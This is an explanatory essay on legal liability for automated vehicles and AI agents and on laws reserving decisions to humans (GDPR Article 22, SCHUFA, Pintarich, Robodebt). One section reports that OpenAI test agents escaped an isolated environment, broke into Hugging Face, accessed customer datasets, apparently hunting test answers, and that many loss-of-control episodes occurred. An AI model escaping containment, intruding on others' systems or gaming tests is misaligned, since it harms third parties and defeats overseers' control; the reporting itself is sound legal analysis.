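Germany had rules for driverless vehicles earlier, having amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow them in approved areas. German law already made a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, strictly liable for injuries it caused, except in events such as natural disasters. Victims could therefore bring the same kind of claim over a driverless shuttle as over an ordinary car. Legislators set a higher liability limit for automated driving, at €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident, whereas the British insurance rule limits only property damage.

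The keeper of a driverless vehicle must also provide a human "technical supervisor", who need not watch the vehicle constantly but must be able to switch it off remotely. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the vehicle cannot pass without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and can propose a way round, which the supervisor may approve. A careless supervisor can be liable too. That could make the supervisor a new crumple zone, especially if one person looks after many vehicles, but because the vehicle stops when it gets stuck, the supervisor at least does not have to decide within seconds.

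German law is harsher than the British Act on people behind the wheel of an automated car. Under rules from 2017, whoever activates the system is still legally the driver. They may look away from the road, but they must take over when the car signals them to or when obvious circumstances require it. A court could therefore blame a driver for missing a warning sign that the car also failed to detect.

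The 2021 amendments also regulate how a vehicle's software handles an unavoidable choice between harms. It must give human life the highest priority, and if lives are at risk either way, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age. Legislators can forbid particular comparisons like this without agreeing on a complete formula for choosing between harms.

### Two crashes under ordinary law

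On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also found that Uber had assessed its risks and supervised its drivers poorly. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was in control. An Arizona prosecutor nevertheless found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment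 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was not doing her main job, so there is some reason to blame her. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine that nearly always worked, and people are bad at that. The criminal process easily handled one driver's mistake but did not address the series of choices made by many people at the company.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would not have protected Vasquez. Under the Act, a car is not travelling autonomously if somebody is watching the road in order to intervene, so a safety driver is not a "user-in-charge", the role the Act protects. The drivers in Wayve's London cars are now in much the same legal position as she was.

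The other crash took place in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator. Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on roads it was not designed for and had led drivers to trust it too much.

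In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the victims, and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, but Tesla had said it would appeal, so the amount was not yet final.

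A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a company, whereas a criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant. That probably explains more of the contrast between the Herzberg and Florida cases than any difference between the machines. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family within days, while the victims in Florida waited more than six years for a verdict.

Britain's insurance rule would not have covered the Florida crash, because Autopilot requires the driver to keep watching. British legislators have tried to address drivers' misplaced trust separately, through limits on marketing. From 7 January 2027 it will be an offence to market a vehicle as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" unless the government has authorised it as an automated vehicle, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). "Autopilot" is not a restricted term, but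 the 2024 Act also bans marketing that is likely to confuse drivers about whether a car can drive itself.

### What a claimant must prove about a software agent

An AI agent that sends emails or pays invoices needs no authorisation like the one for British cars, and no public register shows which company is responsible for it. Courts mostly apply ordinary law. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal considered a claim by a passenger whom Air Canada's website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*) and ordered the airline to pay.

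California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, makes that common-sense answer law. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still raise other defences, including that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shared the fault with others. In a negligence claim, the claimant must still prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss.

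The law therefore bars a company from blaming the machine but lets it argue that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. For an unpredictable agent, the two arguments can amount to much the same thing. Blycha and colleagues point out that the law generally asks whether people could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. They are also promoting their own scheme for registering agents, but this point is fairly standard negligence law. Developers have now published several cases of agents exceeding their instructions, so a company that deploys an agent can hardly claim that such behavior was unforeseeable.

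The European Union has gone further for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if nobody was careless. The claimant must prove three things:

- They suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers.
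- The product was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect.
- The defect caused the damage.

A court deciding whether a product is defective can consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut it. But manufacturers can generally escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

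Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, excluding property and data they use purely for work. If an agent sends a company's money to a fraudster, the company cannot claim under the directive. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who have to prove fault, for instance by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims that require proof of fault still depend on each country's own law.

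Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability for whoever deploys an agent as an open question, and warn that companies might avoid agents if they could not insure against that liability. Car insurers have decades of accident records, and one car can do only limited damage, but a single fault in a widely used AI model could bring thousands of claims at once.

### What followed the Hugging Face breach

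In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped an environment that OpenAI had intended to isolate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the test answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions over five days and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

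Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents had carried it out. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would have had to trace the agents before it could hold anyone responsible. OpenAI later published a technical account and tightened its safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued the company on 16 November (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

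Bonta claims that OpenAI broke a law on unfair business practices by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on either claim by the time of those reports.

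The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents, but publicly reported 27. The larger figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks. In one episode, on 20 September, OpenAI's systems allegedly detected within minutes that an agent had escaped during training, but the run continued for another two hours until people stepped in. If that is right, the monitoring worked but was not connected to an automatic stop.

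IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports another allegation, that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. The sites reportedly included a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said in October that it had notified the affected organisations. The remedies listed in press accounts of the California case do not include compensation for the Australian government or for anyone whose records an agent might have accessed.

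If Hugging Face sued for damages, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing in its defence that AI agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as it wrote in August. Bonta's case hardly needs such a rule, because its theory treats the agents' independence as part of what OpenAI did wrong. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

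The European directive would have been little help even if it had already applied and the breaches had happened in Europe. Hugging Face could not claim under it because it is a company. A patient could claim, but not for a loss of privacy alone, which does not count as damage. OpenAI says the main model involved was an internal research model, so OpenAI may never have placed the relevant product on the market.

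The financial penalty could be trivial. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both of the OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. The court might instead count each misleading statement as a violation, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But a court order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the fines. So far, OpenAI has published its own reports and a state government has sued it under general laws, but no court has held it liable to any victim.

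### Could weapons have similar rules?

With few changes, governments could extend the British offence of misleading the regulator to weapons. The officials who review a new weapon rely on error rates supplied by its manufacturer and the army's own testers. A law could require a named person to vouch for those rates and punish that person for falsifying or hiding them. The punishment could be more severe if a civilian then died in the way the true rates would have predicted. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit civilians. Armies would want the rates kept secret, but a court can hear such evidence behind closed doors, and a classified register could record who vouched for each weapon's rates.

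The law can also compensate victims first and settle fault afterwards, as Britain already does in a limited way. If an uninsured vehicle in the service of the Crown causes an accident while driving itself, the 2018 Act makes its owner liable. So if a self-driving army lorry that met the Act's conditions ran over a farmer in Kent, the state would have to pay without proof that anyone was at fault. The Act would not cover a farmer killed abroad by the same army's munition. Crootof's war torts would close most of this gap. Insurers usually exclude war, but a government could pay such claims from its own budget. The obstacle is that governments do not want to owe money to people in the places they attack.

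Giving soldiers the civilian operator's immunity without the protections that accompany it would be dangerous. A user-in-charge can reasonably be excused because a company has taken over responsibility for the driving and the victim can claim from an insurer. A soldier's victim might have to claim against a foreign state with immunity and a contractor with its own defences. Excusing the soldier as well could leave nobody legally responsible for the death.

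The safety standard for self-driving cars would be the hardest rule to transfer to weapons, for both technical and legal reasons. A regulator can compare a car with careful drivers because millions of people take the same driving test and the police record many of their crashes. There is no similar record of how often careful soldiers mistake farmers for fighters. A car can also stop at the roadside when its confidence is low or it loses contact with its supervisor. A munition could disarm itself, but it would then do so wherever the enemy jams its communications link.

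Legislators also have a stronger electoral incentive to write liability rules for autonomous cars than for autonomous weapons, because the cars can injure their own voters, while people near a military target usually live in another country.

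## Why do some laws reserve decisions about people to humans?

British law lets an approved car drive itself and specifies in advance who pays if it hits somebody. Some laws, however, require a person to take part in decisions about loans, benefits and jobs. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018.

### What Article 22 covers

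Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision in three cases:

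- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

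Article 22 of the GDPR reserves less to humans than it appears to, because where an exception applies, software can decide every case and a person has to review only those where somebody objects.

Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 of the GDPR was a ban or only a right that people had to invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) examines the dispute at length. Suppose a lender's software turns down 10,000 applicants and 50 of them object. If Article 22 is only a right to invoke, the lender has to deal with the 50, but if it is a ban, the lender needs an exception that covers all 10,000 before using the software. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that it is a ban, calling it a "prohibition in principle" that applies even if nobody complains.

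### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union made that ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. It calculates the score by grouping the person with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as the group did.

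A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her the data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

The judges held that Article 22 still applied to SCHUFA. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The score therefore played a determining role, so producing it was itself an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank might owe OQ an explanation without having the information to give one, while SCHUFA would have the information but no duty to share it with her.

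Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. This leaves the boundary unclear. A bank that refuses 98 out of 100 people with low scores is plainly relying on the score, but a bank whose staff read the applicants' bank statements and lend to 30 of them may not be.

If Israeli officers approved the names Lavender listed as hastily as the army's critics say, then by the same reasoning the listing would count as the decision, although the GDPR does not govern Israel's targeting.

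### A right to an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a later case, C-203/22, from Austria. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. Yet the information the agency gave her afterwards suggested that her credit was very good.

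The judges held that the agency must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The agency could do this by telling her how much different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three more years. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not follow it. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

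With that explanation, she could correct a wrong address, or argue that moving house is weak evidence of whether someone will pay a phone bill. She could do either even if no human made the original decision.

### A letter that nobody had thought about

The European judges considered the effect on the person, whereas most of the judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) considered what had gone on in an official's mind.

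Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 an official named Celantano typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43. The letter described this sum as including interest. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and waived only part of the interest. If the letter had stood, he would have saved about $318,000.

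Two of the three judges ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision generally has two elements, a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. They agreed with him about the natural meaning of the letter, but Celantano had not reached any conclusion about the interest. He had not read the letter before it went out, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much. The two judges accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

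The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. Celantano was doing his ordinary job, he had the authority to waive the interest, and anyone reading the letter would have taken it for a decision. Kerr compared the case to one in which an official dictates a correct letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. A court order is also a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended. He doubted that such cases would stay rare, because departments already used software for bulk decisions that no human considers individually.

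Kerr's view is more persuasive, because a taxpayer can read a letter but cannot know what its sender was thinking. The majority's test also rewards inattention, since the tax office's position would have been weaker if Celantano had read the letter before sending it. The majority could reply that the public should not lose money because of a typing error. But the tax office chose not to argue that the letter was an invalid decision, which the law sometimes lets an agency remake. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) reports that Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

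The two courts interpreted very different laws, but their tests would conflict if applied to the same facts. Nobody at SCHUFA reached a conclusion about OQ, so under the Australian test there might have been no decision until the bank acted.

### Treating a computer's output as an official's decision

Legislators can avoid the problem by declaring that a computer's output counts as an official's decision, which lawyers call "deeming". Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 contains such a provision. Australian social security law lets the head of the department arrange for a program to make decisions, and treats each one as the head's own. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions that let computers decide for officials, covering 11 federal agencies.

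A deeming provision gives a claimant a decision to challenge and an official who legally made it. However, it can't supply reasons that nobody had, and it doesn't make an unlawful decision lawful. Australia's Migration Act also lets the minister replace certain computer-made decisions with more favourable ones, which can correct some errors if somebody notices them.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

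Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The software spreads the $26,000 evenly over the whole year, as $1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the software calculates that she was entitled to nothing and must repay all $6,500. She actually owes nothing, even though the software's arithmetic is correct.

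The law based these benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, which an annual average cannot show. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, also found the method unlawful in 2023. It reported that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay $475 million in compensation, on top of an earlier settlement of $112 million.

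People who received a Robodebt letter had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2017 a Senate committee found a "fundamental lack of procedural fairness" at every stage of the scheme, as Huggins recounts.

An official at the end of the process would have helped only if they could question the rule. One with orders to use averages would have produced the same false debts by hand, though far more slowly. The department made about 20,000 such checks a year before automating them and reached about 20,000 a week afterwards. An official who had to ask employers for payslips, as officials often did under the old process, would have seen that the average was wrong.

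Blycha and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes the failure to a lack of auditable records linking the policy to its operation. Such records might have exposed the error sooner, but the lawyers' warning suggests that missing information was not the main problem.

### Looser and stricter rules

Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but Britain has replaced it in the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the change. A British lender no longer needs a contract, a law or the customer's consent before it lets software alone decide on loans. It must still tell customers about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act also tightens the rules by counting a decision as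 solely automated if it has no "meaningful" human involvement, so a clerk who clicks "approve" without looking should not exempt it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't require a person to make each decision. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring, dismissal and eligibility for public benefits. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies in the meantime.

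Rules on dismissal have become stricter. In 2026 California banned employers from leaving a dismissal to AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar ban a year earlier because he thought its notice requirements were too broad. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close the account of someone who works through an app, such as a delivery rider. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. Canada's directive on automated government decisions ranks them by impact, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest of the four levels, according to Blycha and colleagues.

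A ban on decisions by AI "alone" is easy to evade if any human involvement exempts a decision. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases of several drivers it had dismissed for alleged fraud. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that the reviewers' role was little more than symbolic and applied Article 22 anyway. California courts will probably have to make the same inquiry.

### What a perfectly accurate machine would change

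A credit score can accurately predict a group's default rate and still lead a lender to treat many of its members wrongly. Suppose an agency predicts that 20% of people with a certain score will fail to repay, and exactly 20% do. A lender that refuses them all turns away 80 people who would have repaid out of every 100. To make no mistakes, a machine would have to identify the 20 who would default. Good evidence that it had done so would also be hard to gather, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

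If such a machine and the evidence did exist, people would have less need of reasons for its decisions, since one purpose of reasons is to reveal mistakes. They would still need reasons to learn what they could change before applying again, and to object to the rule itself. The woman with the false debt could check every sum and find no error, so to challenge the debt she would have to know that the software had used an average. But a company or agency can explain a decision that software made, so the need for reasons does not justify reserving the decision to a human.

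A hearing gives the decision-maker facts, which a flawless machine would already have. It also lets people argue about how those facts should affect the decision. A father who missed three loan payments while his child was in hospital may not dispute that he missed them. He wants someone to use discretion and treat them differently from other missed payments.

The best reason to keep humans making decisions is that some laws require discretion. Under the law in Pintarich's case, the tax office may waive interest if special circumstances make it "fair and reasonable" to do so. There is no agreed answer for measuring a machine's accuracy here, just as there is none for excessive civilian harm in war. Software could apply limits that officials had chosen earlier, but those officials could not have considered every kind of hardship. This argument does not apply where the law leaves nothing to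 judge. If a claimant has reached pension age and the records are right, a flawless machine can grant the pension, and involving an official would only delay it.

Even if a machine made no errors, people would still need someone to appeal to, because the rule it applied could be unlawful. That person must be able to change the outcome, and preferably the rule too, but need not have made the original decision. A court can fill this role when software makes the decision, provided the law recognises the software's output as a decision.

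Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* gives another reason, to protect people from becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision. Like the dignity argument about killing in war, this reason applies even if the machine makes no mistakes. It is less convincing for a loan than for a killing, and a clerk who sends a standard refusal hardly shows the applicant more respect than a machine would.

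### Are human deciders any better?

Humans can be very inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami's immigration court had an 88% chance of success before one judge and a 5% chance before another in the same building. Differences between the applicants are very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Software that gave the same answer on the same facts would at least remove this inconsistency, though it might do so by refusing nearly everyone.

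Humans may also predict less well than programs. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared a program with New York judges who decided which defendants to release before trial. It estimated that the program could reduce the crimes that released defendants commit by up to about 25% without jailing more people. This was a simulation, and the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. It also tested only prediction, and judges may have reasons for release that the program was not designed to consider, such as a defendant's need to care for her children.

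Human decisions are not necessarily easier to challenge either. By the time of the trial, Celantano could not remember his conversation with Pintarich or explain how the sentence about interest had got into his letter. An official can also give a respectable reason that played no part in the decision. An investigator with access to a program can resubmit an application with only the applicant's age or address changed, which nobody can do with an official.

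However, a faulty program can harm everyone it assesses, while an unfair official harms only the people whose cases that official handles. Robodebt repeated one error across hundreds of thousands of people. This later helped the victims, because they had all been assessed by the same method and could challenge it together in a class action. If hundreds of officials had made different mistakes, each victim might have needed a separate case.

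Canada's immigration department lets software approve an applicant's eligibility in some routine visa applications, but only an officer can refuse an application. People who get what they asked for rarely want a hearing, so officers can focus on those who do. But the officers then see mainly the applications that the software did not approve, and they may start to treat the lack of automatic approval as evidence against the applicant.
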